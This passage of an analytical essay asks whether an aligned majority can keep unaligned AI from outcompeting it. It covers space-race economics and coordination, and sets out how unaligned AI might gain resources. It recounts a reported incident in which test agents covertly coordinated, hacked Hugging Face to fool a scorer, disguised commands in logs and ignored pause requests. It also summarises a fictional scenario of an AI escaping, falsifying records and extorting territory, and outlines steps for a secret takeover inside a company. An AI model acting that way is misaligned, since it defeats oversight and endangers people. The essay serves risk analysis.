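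| Size of the prize compared with everything already owned | Majority's best spending | Rival's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.09 | 5.3% |
| 10 times as large | 0.31 | 3.0% |
| At least 100 times as large | 0.99 | about 1% |

For a prize a billion times as large as its current wealth, the majority should spend everything it can spare. That keeps the rival to 1%, and the waste is negligible next to the prize because nobody can use up more than they own. The danger is a long series of races in which each prize is about as large as what the racers use up to win it. Hanson's colonists face such a series because they advance from one oasis to the next. Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that expanding in a few very long trips gives competitive pressures much less time to act.

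### How much a race would burn

Greenblatt doubted that anyone could get a larger fraction of the universe by burning more resources. As he understood it, a party could send an enormous number of probes at close to top speed using a very small fraction of its resources. He said he hadn't looked into this seriously and might be completely wrong.

Sandberg's calculations support him about speed. Suppose a civilisation makes a fraction $f$ of its available mass into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses. The probes' speed is

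$$v=c\sqrt{1-f^2},$$

where $c$ is now the speed of light. If half the mass goes into probes, they travel at 87% of the speed of light. If a tenth does, they travel at 99.5%, and if a hundredth does, at 99.995%. Most of the extra fuel therefore buys very little speed. One solar system's mass would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light.

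Small differences in speed can still decide who reaches a resource first. Over a billion light-years, travelling one part in a billion faster saves about a year. Sandberg concludes that the richer side wins everything if both sides can see each other's launches and neither has reached a speed limit. It sends the same probes to the same places and uses its extra resources to make each one faster. By this reasoning, Davidson's country with 60% of output could take all the unclaimed resources, and a united majority with 99% could keep its rival out by spending only slightly more than the rival does.

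But dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can go. Once both sides reach that limit, extra resources can only go toward more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. A probe may arrive ahead of a competitor by luck, or the competitor may hit something on the way. The chance of winning then depends on how many probes each side launches, so a country with 60% of the resources might expect roughly 60% of the stars. Nothing naturally limits how many resources the two sides might burn in the race.

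Dai moved to a similar position after others objected that a few more decimal places of speed would hardly help. He suggested that a party could send more colony ships, and warships to escort them. Probes might also be unable to cross more than, say, ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies. If so, and if colonists could harvest stars quickly, those in the middle would keep finding new targets at the edge of their range. Both men seem to be partly right, since speed takes few resources but a contest in numbers could take a great many. Which matters more depends on how far a single probe can travel.

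A poorer party can also win by planning better. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe straight to a target 200 light-years away, and it arrives after 240 years. If the other, poorer group does the same, it needs at least 361 years. But if it first collects resources from nearby space, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to collect for more than 7 years but no more than 40. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby resources itself.

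Dai also raised the possibility that the total value depends on how the parties divide the mass, because black holes might let an owner get more than twice as much value from twice as much mass. If value rose with the square of mass, a party with 99% of all mass could get 98% of the possible value, while 99 groups that each used 1% separately would get about 1% between them. The majority would then need to pool its resources after the race as well as during it.

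### Rivals that value expansion itself

A paperclip maximiser doesn't want to use up a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner, because it could have made those resources into paperclips. It has the same reason as everyone else to want a race to stop. Carlsmith contrasts it with what he calls locusts, which value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A locust would rather race than accept half of the universe in exchange for stopping, and no one could negotiate an end to an arms race with locusts that love building weapons.

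Suppose, in the two-galaxy model, that new galaxies as large as the first come within reach one after another, and every party does what is best for it in the current race. A rival that starts with 0.01 wins 10% of the first new galaxy and 32% of the second, whatever its values, because it has so little that it spends everything. This difference starts to matter in the third race. By then, a paperclip maximiser has enough to hold something back, and it splits the galaxy evenly with the majority. A locust still spends everything, and takes 56% of the third new galaxy and 75% of the fourth. A majority that looked ahead would spend more on the first race, when the locust is weakest.

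Greenblatt thinks strongly locust-like values are unlikely. Carlsmith is less confident, because parties that begin to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage. Competition could therefore push values in this direction even if nobody starts with them. He also cautions against assuming that a universe of locusts would be worthless, since locusts would have to be highly intelligent and might be conscious.

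How much damage locusts could do depends partly on whether others can defend what they have claimed. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it perhaps 80% likely that defence would have the advantage in space, so doing nothing about locusts might lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith said he was surprised at how confident people are about space warfare. One argument that defence has the advantage, which Sandberg uses, is that owners could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would gain nothing. This wouldn't deter an invader that wanted something other than resources.

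Even if the 80% figure is right, strong defence protects only what somebody has already claimed. It gives everyone more reason to race, because whoever reaches a star first can keep it. The same commenter worried that a rush to launch would disadvantage people who want to think first.

### Agreements before launch

Parties that all want to avoid a race have to agree before their probes are too far apart to control. A colony a thousand light-years away would take two thousand years to answer a message. Sandberg found that expansion doesn't have to waste much, but he warned that the waste could be enormous if nobody set good ground rules before contact was lost. Resources may be worth much more in the far future, when computing would take less energy because the universe would be colder. He estimates that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of $10^{30}$.

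In the two-galaxy model, a bloc with 0.99 and a rival with 0.01 would together save 0.10 by not racing. The rival would accept no less than the 0.10 it can get by racing, and the bloc would give up at most 0.20. If they split the savings evenly, the bloc gets 1.85 and the rival gets 0.15, or 7.5% of the total. The bloc ends up with more than it would by racing, but its share of the total falls even further.

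The majority might try to get better terms by threatening to break up into 99 competing groups if the rival doesn't accept 1%. But the majority would lose 0.80 by carrying out this threat, so the rival has little reason to believe it. As with extortion, the side with more to lose is in a weaker bargaining position.

Some parties may not want an agreement. According to *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments*, a player may prefer conflict to bargaining if the two sides differ enough in strength and can invest in their positions beforehand, for instance by arming, even though bargaining is efficient once both have invested. A party with 1% of the resources might also sign an agreement and then launch in secret, since by Sandberg's analysis, the weaker side has good reason to try a stealthy early start.

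Inspectors might be able to detect a launch by the energy it uses. One of the payloads Sandberg considers weighs 30 grams, and launching it at 87% of the speed of light, with enough fuel to stop, would take about as much energy as a two-megaton bomb releases. That much energy would be easy to notice on Earth, but perhaps not among many large solar power stations close to the Sun. The smallest payload he lists weighs less than a millionth of a gram. Launching it the same way would take only about as much energy as 60 kilograms of TNT releases, which inspectors could easily miss.

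### Limits on expansion and their dangers

The simplest limit would be a ban on launches until the parties had agreed on how to divide space. Christiano estimates that they would lose almost nothing by waiting fifty years. Racers may want to wait anyway, because a later probe with better technology can overtake an earlier one. A ban would therefore be a smaller sacrifice than most restraints, but it would have to cover everyone.

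In later work, Hanson (2008) wrote that how our descendants treat space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, considers what could make such coordinated restraint possible. He focuses on how competition can lead to futures that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which left early farmers more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers but fed larger populations that could win fights over land.

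Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that people don't want.
- Strong coordination among many parties could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots, moved one spot over each day and policed the system themselves.
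- A strong advantage for defence could let each community ignore competitive pressure and live as it likes.

If competition would win unless a world government, coordination or defence restrained it, the chance of an unchosen future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Assadi doesn't argue for a particular figure. Someone might, for example, give a world government a 30% chance, coordination a 30% chance if there is no world government, and defence an 80% chance if there is neither. That leaves about a 10% chance that all three are missing.

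Alanya's fishers could see one another every day, but colonists at different stars would learn of a violation centuries late. A world government would have the same problem unless it built its rules into the probes. Assadi thinks advanced AI might be able to keep such rules unchanged indefinitely by correcting copying errors and resetting systems whose goals had drifted. If so, whoever wrote the rules would decide for every colony, and later generations might have no way to correct a mistake.

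Carlsmith finds the control needed to prevent locusts frightening, even though he thinks the best futures may require some of it. It could mean limiting who may reproduce, build weapons, settle new places or develop new technology. He compares this to Cronus, who ate his children because he had heard that they would overthrow him. People who propose such controls usually imagine wise ones, but they might get a totalitarian or merely incompetent government, and either could stop people from learning and experimenting. Assadi also warns that attempts to restrain competition could fail or create serious risks.

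A narrower authority that only inspected launches and enforced an agreed division of space would interfere less with how people live. But it would still need enough power to stop the strongest party on Earth from launching, and a group that took control of it could claim the stars for itself.

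## Unaligned AI deployed while aligned actors hold the majority

In the examples so far, an unaligned AI starts with 1% of the world's resources or some other assumed share. A real system would have to get its share from somebody. It could steal resources after escaping from its developer, receive them from a user who wants to do harm, or win the trust of people who then hand over theirs. It could also control part of the economy from the start because people already use it to run that part. The check on the 99% claim that is most likely to fail depends on how the system gets its first resources.

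### An AI that escapes its developer's supervision

An AI that escapes leaves its developer's chips behind and has to steal or rent others, so at first it would hold far less than 1% of the world's resources. If it starts with a millionth, its holdings have to double about 13 more times than everyone else's do to reach 1%. With the growth rates used earlier, where the AI doubles every nine months and the majority every twelve, that takes 40 years. An AI that doubled every month, perhaps by breaking into more and more computers, would need about 15 months.

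Having few resources is a serious handicap for an unaligned AI. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, an AI called Agent-4 could copy itself out of the American company that built it, but it treats this as a last resort because it would have little computing power, no powerful allies and no excuse if caught. Instead, it lets Chinese hackers steal it, which gives it access to a large company's chips.

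EleutherAI, a research group, cites 2025 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI models can't yet replicate on their own in the wild. Models have improved a lot since then. In early 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at a related ability, hiding a rogue deployment (copies of an AI that run without their developer's permission). In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR concluded that agents from that February and March couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from "an active investigation by the company".

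#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products. It meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board in less than a week.

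The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, but within hours they had found other ways to produce the required answers. They believed the scoring program would check how they had found each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the scorer never made this check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

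The incident is relevant to Christiano's worry that AI systems may unite more easily than people. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. But the agents also got in each other's way, and OpenAI found that one had complained that another ignored its requests to pause.

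Still, these agents were taking the same test, so they could cooperate without giving up anything they were trying to achieve. OpenAI believes they got the habit of communicating from training that taught agents to work together. Two systems with different goals would have to agree on how to divide the world, and the July attack doesn't show that they could.

#### Why OpenAI noticed late

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who later handled security didn't know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. On July 4, heavy use by the agents knocked out an internal service. The security team's repair wiped the messages, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new board by July 8.

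Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connected its agents to the attack.

About eight weeks therefore passed between the first warning staff noticed and the discovery of what it meant. In the earlier example of an AI preparing a surprise strike, if the majority had a 20% chance of discovering the AI each month, a successful attack became very unlikely. The July incident suggests that a warning shouldn't count as a discovery until somebody understands it and acts on it.

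This is compatible with METR's conclusion from early 2026, which assumed that the company was already investigating. OpenAI needed only a day once it started looking, but nothing had prompted it to look sooner. It also helped that Hugging Face, the victim, was a separate company with its own security staff, who reported the attack before OpenAI knew about it. A majority with many independent members has more people who might notice a problem.

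The delay could have been longer if the agents had been hiding from people. Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or play a long game. In about 7% of the agent records that METR examined, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. These false entries were small experiments aimed at the scoring program, but human investigators read the same records. OpenAI has since increased its monitoring, so a similar attempt might fail sooner.

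#### What a test can show about lasting power

The attack is weak evidence that an unaligned AI could gain and keep a share of the world's resources. OpenAI supplied every chip the agents ran on, and the agents didn't have to earn money, pay for electricity or survive a determined attempt to shut them down. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended. Nothing in their behaviour suggests a plan for the next decade. Breaking into a company is also much easier than keeping what was taken once the owners and the police are looking for it.

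METR's evidence has limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at July 7 to July 13. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report mentions it.

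Copying the strategy of an escaped AI that starts out poor is mostly irrelevant, because a majority with nearly all of the world's resources should be able to stop it if somebody finds it in time. Because that depends on finding the AI in time, the majority's ability to stop a small rival is the check most likely to fail. Signs of such an AI would include unexplained use of chips, stolen accounts and overloaded services. It could avoid most of these by growing slowly, but then it would take decades to matter.

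### Malicious deployment

Solving alignment would not stop people from deploying AI to do harm, because a terrorist group's AI can obey the group perfectly and still be unaligned with everyone else. Better alignment techniques would even help the group, because it too needs an AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own.

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Some models are open, meaning the developer publishes the files needed to run them. Refusal training offers less protection with these models because anyone with a copy can try to train the refusals away. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to soon be about as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

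A group that downloads such a model still needs chips to run it. According to Forlini, OpenAI let some of its agents do far more reasoning on each problem than its public products allow, and it found that agents using extremely large amounts of reasoning were the main cause of the incident. A criminal group with a few hundred chips couldn't run hundreds of agents like that for days. So attackers may be more than four months behind in what they can do, even if the models they download are only four months behind.

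The number of groups also matters. If 1,000 groups have a model capable enough for a catastrophic attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of attempting one in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 63%. With 100 groups, it is about 10%. Keeping the most dangerous abilities out of open models would therefore help even if it didn't stop everyone. It would also give defenders more time to find and repair weaknesses with the best models before attackers have similar ones.

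#### Small groups and large states

A small group would hold a tiny part of the world's resources and might never try to gain more, since it doesn't need to grow if it only wants to destroy things. The majority gains nothing by copying such a group. The danger depends on whether one attack can do enormous damage, and so on the balance between attack and defence.

A state could hold much more. Suppose a government with 20% of the world's resources directs its AI systems against everyone else. Those holding the other 80% can divide into four groups, each with as many resources as the government, which is enough to guarantee an expected share of 80% in Taylor's model. But the majority can't easily switch off the state's data centres, because the state's army defends the territory they are on, and inspectors need the state's permission to search them.

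On the other hand, a state's leaders have cities and wealth to lose and usually want to stay alive, so others can deter them by threatening to retaliate. Deterrence is less useful against a group whose members expect to die. It may also fail if a government has let an AI make its military decisions, because the AI may not care what happens to the country. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two unaligned AIs influence several governments but don't share those governments' fear of retaliation.

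In both cases, the checks most likely to fail are the ones about threats and first strikes. A majority might get a warning from unusual purchases, spies or a member of the group who changes their mind. Because people can inform on each other, the majority has a source of warning it wouldn't have against an AI acting alone. But as AI systems take over more of the work, an attack would need fewer people, so fewer would know about it in advance.

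### People who trust the wrong AI

Christiano feared that people might willingly give their resources to an unaligned AI. Such an AI doesn't have to steal anything or hide its wealth, and everyone involved may be acting legally. If the owners of 10% of the world's resources hand them over, the majority's share falls from 99% to 89% and the unaligned share rises from 1% to 11%. This reduces the majority's advantage from 99:1 to about 8:1.

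AI Futures Project imagines how this could happen. American officials become suspicious of Agent-4 and order a test in which it and Elara-3, a rival company's AI, examine each other. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has already changed its own records to remove the clearest evidence, and it draws attention to anything suspicious about Elara-3. Human scientists can't be sure which AI is right. The president orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway, but by then copies of it exist elsewhere.

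Agent-4 then publishes itself online and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down because it wouldn't serve American dominance, and offers to help their countries catch up. The United States responds by offering other countries 15% of its AI computing power if they let inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4. Many accept, but more than a dozen others fear depending on the Americans and start using Agent-4 for unimportant tasks. As tensions rise, many countries let it control drones and missiles.

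These leaders have understandable reasons. They don't fully trust Agent-4, but they trust the United States even less, and they believe they can turn the system off. Their mistake is to compare the risks only as they stand on the day they accept the offer, because Agent-4 becomes harder to remove with each job they give it.

In the scenario, aligned and unaligned AIs each have advantages. An aligned AI can tell the truth about its goals, so investigators have no inconsistencies to find in its account. People can also help it once they work out which system to trust. An unaligned AI can use harmful methods and doesn't need anyone's permission. For example, Agent-4, the unaligned AI, helps criminals because governments that struggle with crime are more likely to want its help.

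#### How the weaker side gets three-quarters of space

Agent-4 and Deep-2, an unaligned Chinese AI, end up weaker than the United States and Elara-3. They would probably lose a war, and they put their chance of taking over the world at 10%. But they have weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, so they offer to leave the Earth alone in exchange for part of space. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets the other 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies.

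This is a very bad deal for someone who values resources in proportion to their amount. They would accept 25% only if refusing carried at least a 75% chance of losing everything. The deal makes more sense for people who care much more about surviving than about owning distant galaxies. If a quarter of space is worth 95% as much to them as all of it, they should accept once the risk of losing everything is above 5%. They would also want to prevent deaths on Earth, which a calculation about shares of space omits.

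So the result depends on one side being more cautious than the other, as in Wei Dai's button game. The majority could do better if it had good defences before the negotiation, or if it had dealt with the unaligned AIs earlier. Kokotajlo, who helped choose the scenario's events, found them a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out. The scenario's author also thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed, and chose the version where it holds partly because that was easier to work out.

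The agreement also involves misplaced trust in another AI, Consensus-1, which the three AIs design to enforce an arms-control treaty. Consensus-1 also enforces the three AIs' division of space, which only a few senior American officials know about. Other leaders accept it because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is. Davidson's suggestion that members of a bloc could build an AI to enforce their commitments carries the same danger, because the AIs that design the enforcer may understand it far better than any government does.

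The check most likely to fail in this case is whether aligned actors keep their majority, which shrinks each time people hand control of something to an unaligned AI. These transfers wouldn't be hard to see, since governments announce contracts and companies tell their investors when they put an AI in charge of something. Recognising them as losses is harder while the owners still regard the AI as theirs. If taking back an important task becomes too expensive or too dangerous to try, the AI has more control than the contract suggests.

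### Unaligned systems inside the majority's own economy

An aligned majority could also be using many unaligned AI systems without knowing it. Suppose aligned actors appear to hold 99% of the world's resources, but unaligned systems run 30% of that. The resources those systems run should count as unaligned, which lowers the aligned share to about 69% and raises the unaligned share from 1% to about 31%.

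The next table shows the same calculation for other cases, along with what the aligned actors could still guarantee themselves by Taylor's theorem. It assumes the worst case, in which all unaligned systems act together.

| Part of the apparent 99% that unaligned systems run | True share of aligned actors | Guaranteed expected share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 5% | 94% | 93.8% |
| 10% | 89% | 88.9% |
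| 25% | 74% | 66.7% |
| 30% | 69% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 49.5% | None |

The miscount does more damage if the majority acts on it. The majority might split into 99 groups and expect each to copy the rival, even though unaligned systems run about 30 of them. The groups that did copy the rival would still limit it, but only if those 30 acted independently of it. The July attack shows why that independence is hard to assume, since OpenAI believed its agents were working separately.

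Resources should count as held by unaligned AI only if people couldn't redirect them if they tried. A system that runs a factory and quietly ignores orders it dislikes has taken resources from the factory's owner, but one that occasionally cheats on a programming task and stops when told to has not. It is hard to measure how many resources people can no longer redirect.

#### A model of uncooperative labour

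In 2026, EleutherAI published a model of one part of this problem, the AI labour that builds more AI. It divides this labour by task into cooperative and uncooperative work, so one AI model can contribute to both. Uncooperative work is behaviour that would fail later, better audits and that tends to reproduce itself in the next generation of systems.

Let $q$ be the uncooperative share. Once people do only a negligible part of the work, it changes according to

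$$q'=\gamma\left(\frac{F_u}{F}-q\right),\qquad F_u=(1-O)\,\bigl(k(1-q)+rq\bigr).$$

Here $F_u$ is new uncooperative labour, $F$ is all new labour, and $O$ is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. The number $k$, which EleutherAI calls leakage, measures how often cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems. The number $r$ measures how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly new systems replace old ones. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so a faster takeoff follows the same path in fewer years.

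EleutherAI starts with $q=5\%$ because companies' tests and monitoring suggest that developers catch AI systems misbehaving in about 2.5% of cases, and it guesses that this is about half of all misbehaviour. It sets $k$ at 0.062 and $r$ at 1, and the starting value of $O$ is about 0.28.

If AI already did all the work, leakage from the cooperative 95% would add 5.9 percentage points to the uncooperative share of new labour, and the uncooperative 5% would add another 5 by reproducing itself. Fixes would remove 28% of this total, leaving about 7.8% of new labour uncooperative, so the overall share would rise from 5% towards 8%. At present the share is steadier because people still do most of the work, so uncooperative AI has less influence over its successors.

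As the share rises, uncooperative systems also get better at avoiding detection. In the model's equations, $O$ eventually falls to about 0.19, and $q$ settles near 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In the central run, the share crosses 10% when AI contributes about ten times as much labour as people do. That happens roughly 1.4 years after AI and people contribute equally, if AI labour keeps growing at the rate EleutherAI assumes.

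EleutherAI then varied the uncertain numbers, and 35% of the runs ended below the 10% line. The following changes would each be enough to bring the central run down to about that line:

- Leakage is about half as high as EleutherAI estimates.
- Uncooperative systems reproduce about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones.
- Developers put three times as much effort into monitoring.
- Developers fix known problems six times as fast.

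#### How much weight the model can bear

Many of these numbers are guesses. The model treats all current misbehaviour as if it could reproduce itself, although most of it can't. If only a tenth of it can, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%. But the model also leaves out sudden changes, such as a new method that lets uncooperative systems spread quickly for a while. When EleutherAI added large swings of this kind, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in only 20% to 27% of runs.

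The model also isn't independent evidence for the 99% claim, because one reason EleutherAI gives for setting $r$ to 1 is the strategy-stealing assumption. Even when both kinds of work reproduce equally well, the uncooperative share rises because EleutherAI assumes that careless work can turn a cooperative system into an uncooperative one but not the reverse. So the majority can shrink through its own mistakes even if each side can copy the other's strategies perfectly.

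The model covers only labour that builds AI, so an uncooperative share of 25% wouldn't mean that a rival owned 25% of the world. The uncooperative share also needn't have a common goal, and could consist of thousands of unrelated bad habits. That would be much less dangerous than a single party of the same size, but it would still make the next generation of AI less trustworthy.

#### How unaligned AI could take over a company from inside

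Cotra describes how unaligned agents with a common purpose could become much more powerful inside an AI company. They would first run copies of themselves in secret and interfere with the systems meant to detect them. The company would keep buying chips and training better models, which the agents could recruit or try to align with their own goals. As the company gave these models more work, the agents would gradually gain control of the company. If governments and armies depended on the same models by then, the agents might be able to seize power by force.

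In August 2026, Cotra predicted that leading agents could probably set up such a secret deployment within six months. She also wrote that, compared with known cases of cheating from half a year earlier, the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". One reader objected that most ways of taking over the world wouldn't be available in six months. Another thought her forecast covered only the first step, the secret deployment, which seems the right reading of her post.

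Her percentage depends on how one measures the distance. The July agents went further than earlier ones in scale, cooperation and deception, but the remaining steps may be much harder. Secret copies would have to go unnoticed for years while engineers replaced the hardware, auditors checked how chips were used and new models arrived with different training. The agents would also need a lasting goal, and one reader suggested that the July agents may only have been trying very hard to finish a task.

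This path is still more worrying for the 99% claim than an escape. An escaped AI has to compete with the majority for resources, whereas one that stays inside a company gets more chips whenever the company grows, and the majority pays for them. Nobody would see the AI's share increasing, because all of its resources would appear in the majority's accounts.

#### What the majority could notice

The most useful sign in EleutherAI's model is whether developers observe more misbehaviour than they do today. Before any observation, a run has a 35% chance of staying below the 10% line. The next table shows how observations change that chance.

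| When developers look | Misbehaviour at or below today's level | Misbehaviour above today's level |
|---|---|---|
| AI and people contribute equally | 60% | 29% |
| AI contributes five times as much as people | 79% | 22% |

A good record is encouraging but not conclusive, because for every run that ends well, EleutherAI found one that ends badly with almost the same observed misbehaviour throughout. A sudden increase in uncooperative labour would usually be visible, since the new systems would need time to develop ways of hiding, but a gradual increase could be much harder to see.

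Developers can improve the count by testing old models with new methods. EleutherAI found that when Anthropic retested the same models with newer audits, the measured misbehaviour tended to rise. The models hadn't changed, so the earlier audits had probably missed some of it. If new methods stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model, developers can better estimate how much the earlier audits missed. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models and records of their work for this purpose. The estimate would always come late, though, and the majority might need it before deciding how much to entrust to the newest systems.

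### The four cases against the checks

A majority can be in a strong position against one kind of rival and a weak one against another. An AI could also change from one kind of rival to another, as Agent-4 does when it escapes from its developer and then persuades governments to host it.

| | Escaped AI | Malicious deployment | Misjudged AI | Unaligned systems in the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
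| First resources | Stolen or rented chips | Whatever its user has | Gifts, contracts and delegated control | Whatever people already use it to run |
| Possible early share | Far below 1% | Far below 1% for a group, perhaps 20% for a state | 10% or more if several governments trust it | 30% in the example |
| Dividing into equal groups | Works | Works against a state, irrelevant to a group that only destroys | Gets harder with each transfer | Most likely to fail, because the majority miscounts itself |
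| Stopping the rival | Most likely to fail, if nobody finds it in time | Possible against a group, very dangerous against an armed state | Its hosts protect it | Could shut down much of the economy |
| Copying its strategy | Works for legal ways of making money | Doesn't help against destructive attacks | Doesn't work for methods that rely on deceiving the hosts | Fails where unaligned systems do the copying |
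| Remaining the majority | Safe unless the AI grows extremely fast | Safe unless a large state grows faster than the rest | Most likely to fail, as people hand over more | At risk if each generation of AI is less cooperative |
| Threats and first strikes | Serious after a long time in hiding | Most likely to fail | Serious once the AI controls weapons | Serious, because the AI may run the defences |
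| Race for space | Matters only if it survives and grows | A state could launch early | Its hosts could launch for it | It may build the majority's own probes |
| What people could notice | Unexplained use of chips, stolen accounts, outages | Purchases and informers, or nothing before an attack | Public transfers that owners can't easily reverse | More misbehaviour in audits, orders that have no effect |
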